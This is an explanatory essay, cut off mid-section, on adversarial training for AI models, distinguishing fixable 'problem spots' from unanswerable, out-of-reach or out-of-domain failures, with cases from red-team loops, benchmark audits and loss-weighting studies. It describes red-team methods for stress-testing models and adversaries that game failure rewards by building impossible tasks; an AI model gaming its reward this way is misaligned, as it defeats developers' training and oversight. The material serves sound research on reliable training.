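# Defining a problem spot for a current model: telling failures that training could fix from cases that are merely hard

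## Why "any input the model fails on" is the wrong target

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by finding inputs on which it does badly and then training it on them. The *actor* is the model in its current state. The *finder* searches for inputs on which the actor fails, and may be a person, an ordinary program or a second model.

The finder proposes an input, the actor responds, and a human judge or an automatic check decides whether the response was a failure. The developers add the failures to the training data and train the actor, then the finder starts again on the changed model. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, ran such a loop in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) to remove failures from a filter meant to keep injuries out of generated text.

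A finder told to bring back anything the actor gets wrong will return too many failures that training can't fix. Some questions have no answer, some answer keys contain mistakes, and some tasks are impossible for any computer. Trying to train away these failures can do damage. The developers want the finder to look for *problem spots*, which are sets of similar inputs that the actor fails on today but would handle correctly after training within the developers' budget. An input that the actor would still fail on after any training within that budget is a *merely hard case*.

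### What training does to a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which together go by the letter θ. Given a prompt *x*, the function assigns a probability to every possible answer *y*. The *loss* on an example measures how little probability the right answer received:

L(θ) = −ln p_θ(*y* | *x*)

A model that puts 90% on the right answer has a loss of about 0.1. At 1% the loss is about 4.6, and the loss reaches zero only at complete certainty. The *gradient* of the loss, ∇L, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this over many examples. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to a model that has finished its main training, usually with a much smaller set of examples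 chosen for some purpose.

The training examples come from a *training distribution*, a range of inputs that each occur with some frequency. The inputs the model receives in use form the *test distribution*. The two are never quite the same, and a model can do very well on average in training but fail on some rare kinds of input in real use. Adversarial training is an attempt to add those kinds of input to the training data before users run into the failures.

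Many tasks have correct answers that can be worded in different ways, so developers let the model try the task and then check the result. Each sampled attempt is called a *rollout*. Because sampling is random, rollouts on the same task differ, and the share that succeed is the *pass rate*, *p*. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or *RLVR*, trains a model on its own rollouts. An automatic check scores each rollout, for example by testing whether a number matches or a program runs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

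A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts on one task and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average from each score, usually divides by the spread of the scores, then makes above-average rollouts more probable and below-average ones less probable. When every rollout in the group fails, or every one succeeds, all the differences are zero, so the model learns nothing from the task.

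### Searching without limits on the input

In early work on adversarial inputs, the finder started from a photograph with a known label and could change each pixel only slightly. A picture of a bird with a little noise on it is still a picture of a bird, so the label stayed correct without further checking, and the actor was wrong if its answer changed.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) removed the restriction. It proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, from any angle or source, to a model that had to label it "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. Attackers would have full access to the model, including its code and parameters. If the model went 90 days without a confident mistake, its developers would win half the prize pool.

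Submitted images had no labelled original, so the contest needed a rule for deciding what each one showed and whether the attack had succeeded. An attack succeeded only if every judge on a human panel agreed that the image was plainly a bird, or plainly a bicycle, and the model confidently gave it the other label. If the judges disagreed, the image did not count, whatever the model's output. This rule prevented attackers from winning with an image that showed neither object clearly, such as a grey smudge.

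The rule deals with ambiguous inputs, but it doesn't test whether training could fix the mistake. This contest hardly needed such a test, because Brown and colleagues chose the task with solvability in mind. People can reliably label any image as one or the other, and existing models could already reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test photographs. They note that never making a confident mistake may be possible only on tasks that are unambiguous in this way. Solvability isn't assured for a maths tutor or a general assistant. Users can ask a question that nobody could answer, and the judges may still all agree that the response was bad.

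### The red team, and when it can stop

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also helped design the contest, had described a more general version of the loop in 2016, with catastrophes in place of wrong labels. An agent works through a series of episodes, and each leaves a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, the developers can ask an oracle whether a transcript is catastrophic. At first, the oracle is simply a person who reviews transcripts. Christiano's example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

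Before each real episode, the agent goes through practice rounds against a red team, a second agent that plays the part of the environment and tries to produce a catastrophic transcript. If the red team succeeds in any round, the developers add that transcript to the agent's training data and restart the practice. The agent goes on to a real episode only after the red team has failed in every round of a series. The developers hope that if a capable opponent cannot produce a catastrophe, the real world won't either.

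Suppose an ideal red team finds a catastrophic transcript whenever one exists. Training on these transcripts then ends only once the agent has reached a policy that never errs catastrophically, whatever the environment does. Christiano assumes that such policies exist, and the bound on the number of corrections is roughly the time the agent needs to learn the best of them, plus one for each episode. If the agent can't reach any such policy, the red team keeps finding catastrophic transcripts forever, and adding them to the training data serves no purpose.

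The oracle must not judge by outcomes alone, because an environment that can do anything could drop a pedestrian in front of the car too close for any driver to stop. So for an outcome to count as "catastrophic", Christiano also requires that the agent made a terrible decision and that its observations were of a kind it could fairly be expected to handle. The scheme doesn't explain how the oracle would determine what is fair to expect, which is the problem of merely hard cases in another form. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a later post that builds on Christiano's work, sets a similar pair of conditions. A model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward should be good enough to satisfy its developers, and requiring acceptable behaviour everywhere should not make the learning problem much harder.

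A misdirected search can waste a lot of time, because failures tend to get harder to find. To show why a red team will always miss something, Christiano supposed in 2018 that the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds to find. The twentieth failure would then take about twelve days and the thirtieth about 34 years. If ten of the first twenty were unfixable, the developers would need decades to find ten more.

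### What a reward for failure brings back

When the finder is itself a trained model, the definition of success becomes a formula, the reward. The simplest choice is the actor's failure rate:

*r*(*x*) = 1 − *p*(*x*)

An impossible task has *p* = 0, so it earns the maximum reward of 1. Training the actor lowers the finder's reward for questions the actor can learn to answer, but not for impossible ones. Suppose the finder finds one question that the actor fails 60% of the time and another that no model could ever answer. They earn 0.6 and 1. If a round of training cuts the actor's failure rate on the first question to 5%, the rewards become 0.05 and 1. A finder that improves by trial and error will therefore drift towards impossible questions.

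In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid, while an adversary chose the agent's starting point, the goal's location and the position of each obstacle. In one version, called minimax training, the adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's score. Blocking off the goal therefore raised the adversary's reward, and it built mazes in which the goal was out of reach. Agents trained this way learned to solve paths about as long as those solved by agents trained on randomly placed obstacles, so rewarding the adversary for the agent's low scores gave no better training than placing obstacles at random.

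A second experiment used a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with an adversary that applied extra torque to the robot's joints. The experimenters first limited the adversary to a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the limit over 300 rounds of training until the two were equal. After that, the adversary could make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of the run.

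Dennis and colleagues replaced the failure reward with a comparison reward, in which the adversary earned a second agent's score minus the first agent's score in the same maze. If the goal is walled off, both agents score nothing, so the adversary earns nothing. They then tested all the agents on human-designed mazes. In one named Labyrinth, agents trained with the comparison reward reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the minimax agents, which were trained with the failure reward. In a harder maze, the figures were 18% and zero. Agents trained on random obstacles solved neither maze. The failure reward therefore did slightly better than random obstacles in Labyrinth, but it did clearly worse than both other methods on an easy test with many scattered blocks.

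Other work on training agents this way describes the same incentive. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), where the adversary designs environments for a web-navigating agent, warns that minimax adversaries have reason to make those environments impossible, and that the agent may then learn nothing. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) makes the same point about game-like levels. All of this evidence comes from simulated worlds, but there is little reason to expect the problem to be smaller in language. An adversary can wall off a goal with a few blocks, and it can write an impossible question just as easily, for example by asking for the number somebody is thinking of.

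### Where the question comes from

In the alignment literature, Christiano seems to have been the first to ask which failures are worth finding, in a handful of posts. *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* poses this as a numerical puzzle. A system predicts the answers that a human would give to 100,000 questions a day, and the human has time to answer only one of them for training. A single unacceptable prediction makes it a bad day. Some good-enough predictor exists, and over any sequence of questions the system's total loss will exceed that predictor's by at most 10 bits. A bad day uses up at least one of those bits, but only if the human happened to answer the question with the unacceptable prediction. Picking questions at random therefore allows up to a million bad days (100,000 × 10). Christiano would be happy with about a thousand, or with any limit that did not grow with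 the number of questions.

A question the system will answer poorly is worth selecting only if the good-enough predictor would do better on it, as *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* explains. On some questions both have a high loss because the human's answer is close to arbitrary, and the system learns almost nothing from a day's feedback on one of those. The useful quantity is the gap between the two losses, but Christiano saw no clear way to estimate it from the system alone.

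The right question, on the other hand, can help a great deal. The shorter companion post, *active learning for opaque predictors*, describes a predictor that gives 50% probability to an accurate model of its surroundings and 50% to the hypothesis that an adversary is feeding it a simulation. The two hypotheses differ in only a few carefully chosen situations. One human answer in one of those situations rules out the simulation hypothesis and prevents every error it would have caused.

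The phrase "problem spots for the current actor" comes from *Synthesizing training data*, another post on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. The post is mainly about a different problem, which is that future inputs may not resemble past training data. Christiano proposes two learned models, a distinguisher that tries to tell training data from real use and a synthesizer that is rewarded for producing examples the distinguisher mistakes for real use. Near the end, he suggests also rewarding the synthesizer for producing inputs that might plausibly occur in use and that the actor fails on.

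Christiano admits that tripping up the actor is hard to define. The target is inputs that the actor finds difficult now but could learn to handle with training, which excludes any that are simply hard or beyond the reach of current techniques. The cases should also be realistic, or at least score high on the importance of the mistake multiplied by the chance of the situation arising. Christiano suggests recognising them by asking the user whether the actor seems like it should be able to do better, or by training the actor on some similar examples to see whether it improves quickly. He also briefly mentions gradients, explicit signs of uncertainty and the behaviour of similar models. He adds that it would be enough to rank two mistakes by how serious or how fixable they are, without scoring either. He does not test any of these proposals in the post.

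### Eight test cases

A definition is easier to judge against specific inputs. The eight below are invented examples that have never been run on a real system. In each, the actor is a model that tutors school pupils in mathematics, and the check either compares the model's answer with a key or verifies it directly.

| Name | Question | What the actor does now | Pass rate | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
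| Ribbon | How many 30 cm pieces can you cut from 2.4 m of ribbon? | Often divides without converting the units | 0.4 | A few dozen similar examples fix it |
| Leap year | How many days after 1 February 1900 was 1 March 1900? | Answers 29, with high confidence; the right answer is 28 | 0 | A short lesson on century years fixes it |
| Answer key | What is 15% of 240? | Answers 36, which is right; the key has 34 | 0, by the key | Teaches the actor an error |
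| Coin toss | Will the next toss of this fair coin be heads? | Guesses | 0.5 | None |
| Hash | Which random 256-bit string produced this hash value? | Gives a wrong string | 0 | None |
| Dosage | How much of this medicine should I give my child? | Names a wrong dose | 0 | Possible gain, in a job the tutor does not have |
| Serial number | What is the serial number of the calculator on my desk? | Makes up a number | 0 | Stores that one number |
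| Competition | A problem from a mathematics olympiad | Fails every one of 128 rollouts | 0 of 128 | None directly; success after practice on easier problems |

A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a short string of fixed length, and cryptographers design it so that nobody can recover the input faster than by guessing. If the input is 256 random bits, there are about 10^77 candidates. But checking a proposed answer takes a fraction of a second, so the question meets every formal requirement for RLVR.

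When the eight inputs are ordered by failure rate, six tie for first place with a rate of 1. These include the leap-year question and the competition problem, which a developer might well want, but also a misprint, a hash, a request for medical advice and a serial number. The ribbon question comes next to last, although it is the quickest to repair of those that are worth repairing and have a pass rate above zero. Ordering by loss is no better. On the hash, even the best possible model can only spread its probability evenly over all the candidates, which gives a loss of 256 × ln 2, or about 177, far more than a school exercise is likely to produce.

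Each case worth training on produces results similar to those of another case in the table that is not. The ribbon question and the coin toss have nearly the same pass rate, and a developer who saw only ten rollouts of each could not tell them apart. On both the leap-year question and the misprinted percentage, the actor gives the same confident answer every time and the check always rejects it, but the actor is wrong about the leap year, while the answer key is wrong about the percentage.

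The leap-year question also resembles the serial number, since in both cases the actor lacks a fact that training can supply. But only the leap-year fact helps with other inputs of the same kind. A model that has learned why 1900 was not a leap year will also get 1800 and 2100 right, whereas learning one calculator's serial number doesn't help with the next calculator.

The competition problem and the hash are the hardest pair to tell apart. The model fails every rollout on both, so under GRPO neither gives the actor anything to learn from. Even 128 failures in a row don't establish that the pass rate is zero, because a true rate of 2.3% would produce such a run about one time in twenty. More rollouts would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show that only the competition problem has a series of easier problems leading up to it.

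## Failures to set aside: unanswerable, out of reach and out of domain

An actor's failures have several causes, and training can remove only some of them. Statisticians separate the causes by comparing the actor with a series of better predictors. Write L(*f*) for the share of questions that a predictor *f* gets wrong, and consider four predictors:

- *f*_best is the best predictor possible. It sees only the question, but has unlimited data and unlimited time to compute.
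- *f*_kind is the best model of the actor's kind, with the same size and design and the best parameters that exist.
- *f*_data is the model of that kind that best fits the training data the developers have.
- *f*_actor is the actor.

The actor's error is then a sum of four parts:

L(*f*_actor) = L(*f*_best) + [L(*f*_kind) − L(*f*_best)] + [L(*f*_data) − L(*f*_kind)] + [L(*f*_actor) − L(*f*_data)]

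The first part is irreducible error, which lies in the questions and answers themselves (called aleatoric in work on uncertainty). The second is error that no model of this kind can avoid. The third comes from too little data, and the fourth from imperfect optimisation, when training did not find the best fit to the data.

Suppose the tutor fails 200 of 1,000 word problems. The best possible predictor would fail 30, because of ambiguous wording and mistakes in the answer key. The best model of the tutor's size would fail 70, and the best fit to the existing data would fail 150. The four parts of the error are then 3, 4, 8 and 5 percentage points. More data and better training could remove at most the last two parts, which total 13 of the 20 points, so a problem spot can contain only error from those two. How much of the 13 points it contains depends on the budget.

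Nobody can observe *f*_best or *f*_kind, so the formula defines the parts without measuring them. A coarser, more familiar version splits the average squared error into bias squared, variance (how much the trained model changes from one training set to another) and an irreducible term. Zhou and Wu (2021) use this version in *Which Samples Should be Learned First* to study which training examples deserve the most weight, but they leave the irreducible term out of their analysis. A finder can't ignore that term, because a search for failures leads to the inputs where it is largest.

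Most of the eight test cases can now be classified. Error on the coin toss is irreducible. So is error on the serial number, because pupils own different calculators and the question doesn't contain the number. Error on the misprinted 34 is also irreducible, because nothing in "What is 15% of 240?" points to that answer. The hash belongs to the second part, since a predictor with unlimited time could try every candidate but no model anyone could build could do so. The ribbon and leap-year failures belong to the last two parts, and the competition problem may too. But the dosage question also belongs there, because a model could learn to answer it and nothing in the formula excludes it.

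### Broken items crowd the failure pool

Suppose a share *b* of the items in a test, say 2%, are broken, so that the check rejects every correct answer to them. The actor fails all of these and some of the sound ones, so if its accuracy is *a*, broken items make up *b*/(1 − *a*) of its failures.

| Accuracy | Failures per 1,000 items | Broken items among them | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
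| 80% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 97% | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 98% | 20 | 20 | 100% |

The test is the same in every row. Training removes failures on valid items but leaves the failures on broken ones, so most of the failures a developer collects from a model that scores 97% come from mistakes in the test.

Real tests can have far more than 2%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems in which a model must fix a fault in real open-source software and pass hidden tests. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and dropping the bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue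 they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the description. Training on that failure would teach a model to guess names. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the tests check fixes for three.

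The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. If a model with that score had failed all 82 flawed problems, it would have failed only about 13 others. But models passed some of the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it recalled release notes that named a parameter missing from the description. So the formula overstates the share of broken items when the actor has seen the answers in training, and a pass doesn't prove that an item is sound.

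OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks and failed 144. Both counts of broken tasks are higher than 144, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair, but the two reviews found only about 30 and 69 of those, too few to explain all of these passes. The model presumably passed the rest through lucky guesses or memory.

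### A contest that rewarded failure

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) collected the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in a way that came close to rewarding contributors for model failures, as they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A question went on to human review only if leading models could not answer it or, if it was multiple choice, did worse than chance. The best 550 questions won $500 or $5,000 each. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the first stage. A question with a wrong answer key passes that stage more easily than a sound one, because even a model that works out the right answer is marked wrong.

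Catching wrong answers then depended on the reviewers. They had graduate degrees in their fields, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, compared the biology and chemistry answers with published literature and found about 29% incorrect or misleading.

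*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole exam. The team counted a problem as valid if it was consistent and gave enough information to determine the answer, and an answer as valid if it was correct for the problem as stated, including its units and format. Outside experts judged each item, several models attempted it eight times as a cross-check, and an internal panel decided. Of the 2,500 items, 668 passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, because experts disagreed or settling the matter needed knowledge they didn't have. The defects they listed include faults of notation and gaps in the worked solutions, so an item that didn't pass did not necessarily have a wrong answer. When the team retested eight leading models, accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or key had been wrong. Many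 of the models' earlier failures on those items were therefore caused by errors in the items.

The exam's makers have since issued cleaner versions. One is HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections from outside experts. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes it as a set to move to when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which only faulty items remain. Another is HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, adopted HLE-Diamond in October 2026 and measured a top score of 68%, by Claude Opus 5.5, but gives no error rate for the set. If 5% of its items were still faulty, they would make up about a sixth of that model's failures, and half of them once a model reached 90%.

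### What training on high losses does

A few bad items in the failure pool might be harmless if training averaged them out. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (2021), using methods that speed up training by concentrating on high-loss examples. One of them, Selective Backprop, compares each example's loss with those of recent examples and selects it with a probability equal to its percentile raised to a power β. With β = 2, an example at the 90th percentile has an 81% chance of selection and one at the median a 25% chance. Overall, the method keeps about a third of the examples.

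The experimenters trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They first gave random labels to none, a quarter or half of the 50,000 training pictures. A random label is right one time in ten, so when half the pictures had random labels, 45% of all labels were wrong. The table shows the lowest error rate on correctly labelled test pictures, averaged over five runs.

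| Training pictures with random labels | Standard training | Selective Backprop, keeping 50% | Selective Backprop, keeping 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28% | 4.26% | 4.39% |
| 25% | 8.53% | 9.03% | 12.28% |
| 50% | 13.27% | 14.66% | 33.73% |

On clean data, the most selective setting learned from a third as many examples with almost no loss of accuracy. With half the labels randomised, it had two and a half times the error of standard training. As the classifier learns the clean pictures, their loss falls, but a frog labelled "truck" keeps a high loss for as long as the classifier correctly classifies it as a frog. Hu and colleagues confirmed that the selected batches contained disproportionately many corrupted pictures. A second method, which uses the loss only when it estimates that doing so will help, mostly switched itself off on the corrupted data. In most of those conditions,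 its error rate was slightly higher than that of standard training, and it saved little or no training.

They also tried selecting the pictures on which the classifier was least certain. This restored a twofold speed-up when half the labels were random, presumably because a classifier can be quite certain about a picture even when its label is wrong. When half the pictures were pure noise, selecting by uncertainty did slightly worse than selecting by loss.

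Hard examples can cause problems even when their labels are correct. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ranked the CIFAR-10 pictures by their average loss during training and trained separate models on the 10,000 easiest and the 10,000 hardest, while an adversary slightly altered every picture. Models trained on the hardest pictures performed only slightly better than a trivial classifier on test pictures, even with longer training and other optimisation methods. Training on the same kind of subset without the adversary gave useful accuracy. Some of the hardest pictures were ambiguous or mislabelled, but many were just unusual examples of their class. Simply removing the hardest pictures was not the best policy either.

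A developer therefore can't tell from a high loss whether to give an example more weight or less. In their review of earlier weighting methods, Zhou and Wu conclude that easy examples should get priority when the data are very noisy, and hard ones when there are too many easy examples. Ranking examples by loss is useful only if the developer knows which situation applies, and the pool of failures from a strong actor is likely to be very noisy.

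### Checking an item before paying for failure

The obvious remedy is to pay the finder only for valid questions. If *v*(*x*) is 1 for a question that passes a validity check and 0 for any other, the reward becomes

*r*(*x*) = *v*(*x*) × (1 − *p*(*x*))

A perfect check would remove the finder's incentive to write broken questions. If the check wrongly passes one broken question in twenty, a broken question earns the finder 0.05 on average, compared with 0.6 for a sound question that the actor fails 60% of the time. Once training cuts the actor's failure rate on the sound question to 5%, the two earn the same, and with any further improvement the broken question earns more. A finder that learns which kinds of broken question pass the check will switch to them sooner. The check therefore has to become stricter as the actor improves.

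In *AR²*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2025) built such a check into a system for training a model to write programs. The finder, which they call the teacher, rewrites a programming exercise as a longer, more confusing story, and the actor must recognise the original task and solve it. Because the task is supposed to stay the same, the tests for the original exercise can still grade the solution. They started with 400 exercises and kept the 300 for which another model, OpenAI's o3, had produced a working test generator and a reference solution, so every original had an answer.

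The finder earns one point for a correctly formatted problem and another if o3 judges the rewrite equivalent to the original. It must earn both before it can earn up to three more points: up to one for using different words from the original, up to one for differing from its previous version, and one if the actor fails. A rewrite that changes the task therefore earns at most one point, which is less than an equivalent rewrite earns even if the actor solves it.

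The check is only as reliable as the judge, and one published example shows how hard the judging is. The original exercise is to count the stretches of consecutive numbers in a list that contain exactly *k* different numbers. For the list 1, 2, 1 and *k* = 2, the answer is 3: the first two numbers, the last two, and the whole list. In the rewrite, each element becomes a node in a graph, consecutive elements are joined, and the task is to count the connected subgraphs with exactly *k* distinct nodes. For the same list, the answer is now 2 if each position is a node, or 1 if each different number is a node. The rewrite matches the original only if "distinct nodes" is read as "distinct numbers", which is not what the words mean. Yeh and colleagues present it as equivalent. An actor that solved the rewrite as written would fail the original tests, and the finder would earn a point for a failure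 caused by its own mistake.

The trained actor solved 20.3% of programming-contest problems from the site AtCoder at the first attempt, compared with 19.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 18.3% before any reinforcement learning. On two other tests, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by less than a point. There was no run without the equivalence check, so the gains can't be credited to the check. Equivalence guarantees only that a question has an answer, and a rewrite that preserves the task perfectly can still be too obscure for the actor to learn anything from.

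### Too hard for which model, and when?

A misprint remains however good models become, but difficulty depends on the model. The second part of the error formula is the gap between the best model of the actor's kind and the best possible predictor, and this gap depends on how large and well designed that kind of model is.

CritPt tests research-level physics. Its second version had 70 questions when Artificial Analysis added it to an index of model ability in October 2026. Seven leading models had solved 30 of them in all five of their attempts, so the testers kept only the other 40. GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of those and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45%, so in the same week at least some of the questions were too hard for one model but not for the other.

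Whether a problem is out of reach can even depend on a model's settings, because developers now let users choose how much computation a model spends before it answers. On the overall index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, for ten times the cost per task. More computation per answer, without any training, may be enough to fix a failure at the low setting.

A note that a task is out of reach should therefore record the actor, its setting, the training budget and the date, and developers should test the task again when any of these changes. Leading models went from passing 23.3% of SWE-Bench Pro to 80.3% in eight months, so a list of impossible tasks from the start of that period would have been largely wrong by the end, even allowing for broken tasks. But most progress of this kind comes with new models, so it doesn't show that a developer could have trained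 an older model to do the same tasks. Whether a failure is a problem spot depends on what training can do for the present actor.

### Domain is a matter of intended use

The dosage question has a correct answer, and a tutor could probably learn it. The developers exclude it because they built the tutor to teach mathematics. An input is *out of domain* if it lies outside the uses the actor is meant to serve.

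Someone has to set that range by writing down what the product is for, because inspecting the model or its training data can't reveal it. Suppose two companies start with identical copies of a language model. One sells it as a mathematics tutor and the other as an assistant for pharmacists. The dosage question is out of domain for the first company and central for the second, even though the parameters and training data are the same.

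Resemblance to the training data is a poor test of whether an input is in domain. A general language model was probably trained on many questions about medicines, so the dosage question would look familiar and be wrongly kept. A new style of examination question would look unfamiliar and be wrongly excluded, although pupils will start asking about it the week it appears. Adversarial training exists partly to find inputs that the training data missed, so a rule that excludes unfamiliar inputs would discard some of the most useful ones.

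Even if the dosage question is excluded as a medical task, the tutor's response still matters, because it names a wrong dose, which could harm a child. The developers may not want to teach the tutor pharmacology, but they can reasonably want it to decline and suggest a pharmacist or doctor. By that standard, the same input is in scope and may belong to a problem spot, because a modest number of examples might teach the tutor to decline. A useful statement of intended use therefore has to cover both the jobs the actor should do and how it should respond when asked to do a different one.

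A serious objection to excluding any failures on these grounds is that the most important ones may occur on strange inputs, because developers have already tested the ordinary inputs. Christiano's red team was meant to search for catastrophes wherever they could occur, and a narrow statement of use would stop the search where it was most needed. Developers also have an incentive to declare awkward failures out of scope.

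Scope should depend on what the actor may meet in use, however rarely. Suppose a pupil breaks off from an exercise on fractions to write that they have swallowed a packet of tablets. If one message in a million is like this, a tutor that receives five million messages a day would get about five of them daily, so the input is clearly in scope even though it is strange. A string of random characters that no pupil would type is out of scope, unless people who want to break the tutor can also send it messages. In that case the tutor will meet inputs designed to cause failures, and the statement of use has to include them. Multiplying the importance of a mistake by the chance of the situation, as Christiano suggests, then helps to decide which inputs the finder should look for first.

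Models also fail on ordinary inputs more often than the objection assumes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find simple and familiar, grouped into families of four closely related tasks. One prompt, for example, asks for the number of coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but they succeeded consistently across a family only 85.8% of the time on average.

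Developers will not foresee everything when they write a statement of use. If an input they excluded turns up in the records of real use, the statement was too narrow. They should widen it to include such inputs and let the finder search them, even when the new failures are embarrassing.

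## What it means to say a model could be trained to handle a case

The direct way to find out whether training would fix a failure is to train the actor and test it again. The definition of a problem spot expresses this before-and-after comparison as a formula.

Let *R* be a set of similar inputs, such as word problems that mix centimetres with metres. The developers draw two random samples from *R*. They train the actor on one sample, *S*, and keep the other, *N*, back for testing. The inputs in *N* are the *held-out neighbours*. The training procedure *T* covers the algorithm, its settings and the source of the correct answers, and *B* is the budget. If θ stands for the actor's parameters before training, the parameters afterwards are

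θ′ = *T*(θ, *S*, *B*)

Write L_N for the share of held-out neighbours that a model fails, and L_E for the share it fails in a sample of its other intended uses. Then *R* is a problem spot for the actor if

1. *R* lies within the actor's intended uses,
2. L_N(θ) − L_N(θ′) ≥ δ, and
3. L_E(θ′) − L_E(θ) ≤ ε.

Here δ is the smallest improvement the developers care about, and ε is the most harm they will accept elsewhere. The developers should average both differences over several runs, because sampling and training are partly random. The formula needs no separate condition that the actor does badly on *R*, because a model that fails on only 10% of the neighbours can't improve by 20 percentage points.

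Suppose the tutor fails 60% of the held-out ribbon questions. After training on a few dozen other ribbon questions, it fails 5% of the held-out ones, while its failure rate on everything else rises from 8.0% to 8.2%. With δ at 20 points and ε at half a point, the ribbon questions are a problem spot.

### What goes wrong without each clause

Without the first clause, the dosage question would count, since the tutor could probably learn the right doses.

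If the test didn't include held-out neighbours, the question about a calculator's serial number would count as one a model could be trained to handle. Training on one pupil's question cuts the failure rate on that question from 100% to zero but doesn't help with any other calculator. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) works through the general case. If each label is a random choice among *k* values, a model may memorise every label it trains on, but its expected loss on new examples can't fall below ln *k*.

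Testing on held-out neighbours doesn't exclude the hash case. Developers could train the tutor to try every 256-bit string in turn until one produces the required value. This method is easy to learn and works on hashes the tutor has never seen, but no computer could finish the search. The budget therefore has to limit the computation the actor uses for each answer, as well as the number of examples and the computation used in training.

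*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that what a learner can extract from data depends on its computing power. One of its examples is a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret seed into a long string of digits. Anyone with unlimited time could work out the seed from part of the string and predict the rest. But no learner that lacks the seed and runs in a feasible time can distinguish a strong generator's output from random digits. Cryptographers have not proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

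The third clause rules out lessons that work on *R* but cause mistakes elsewhere. Suppose the developers correct the leap-year mistake with questions about February in 1700, 1800 and 1900, where the answer is always 28. The tutor could learn the rule for century years, or it could learn that February always has 28 days. Either lesson would give the right answer for 2100, a held-out neighbour, but the second would make the tutor wrong about 2024.

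A single average may not show this. If one question in a thousand concerns February in an ordinary leap year, failing all of them adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the overall failure rate, well within the half-point tolerance. Developers should also measure L_E separately on the kinds of input closest to *R*.

The misprinted answer key shows that the definition also depends on how the developers mark the neighbours. One misprint is harmless here, because learning that 15% of 240 is 34 doesn't help with any other percentage. A consistent mistake is more dangerous, such as a key that adds successive discounts, so that 20% off followed by 10% off comes to 30% off when the right answer is 28%. Training on this key would teach the tutor the wrong rule. If the developers used the same key to mark the held-out neighbours, the tutor's score would improve and the set would pass. They need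 to mark the neighbours with a check that doesn't share the key's mistakes.

### Why the definition applies to a set

If a case consists of a single input, developers have no similar inputs to test, so they can't tell whether the model has learned something general or memorised the answer. A single failure is also weak evidence that the model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which links test failures to the choice of new training data, lists an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording, and a fault in the program that reads the answer as accidental causes of failure. It defines capability as a model's stable pattern of performance over "capability slices", which are groups of test items that share similar conditions.

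Capability can also be defined for single tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of success. Success is practically impossible below one threshold, the model is reliable above a higher one, and the tasks in between are the frontier of its learning. These categories describe the model with its present parameters, so the competition problem and the hash both count as practically impossible.

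Using sets has its own problem, because every input belongs to many sets and the verdict depends on which one the developers choose. The figures below are invented, and δ is again 20 points.

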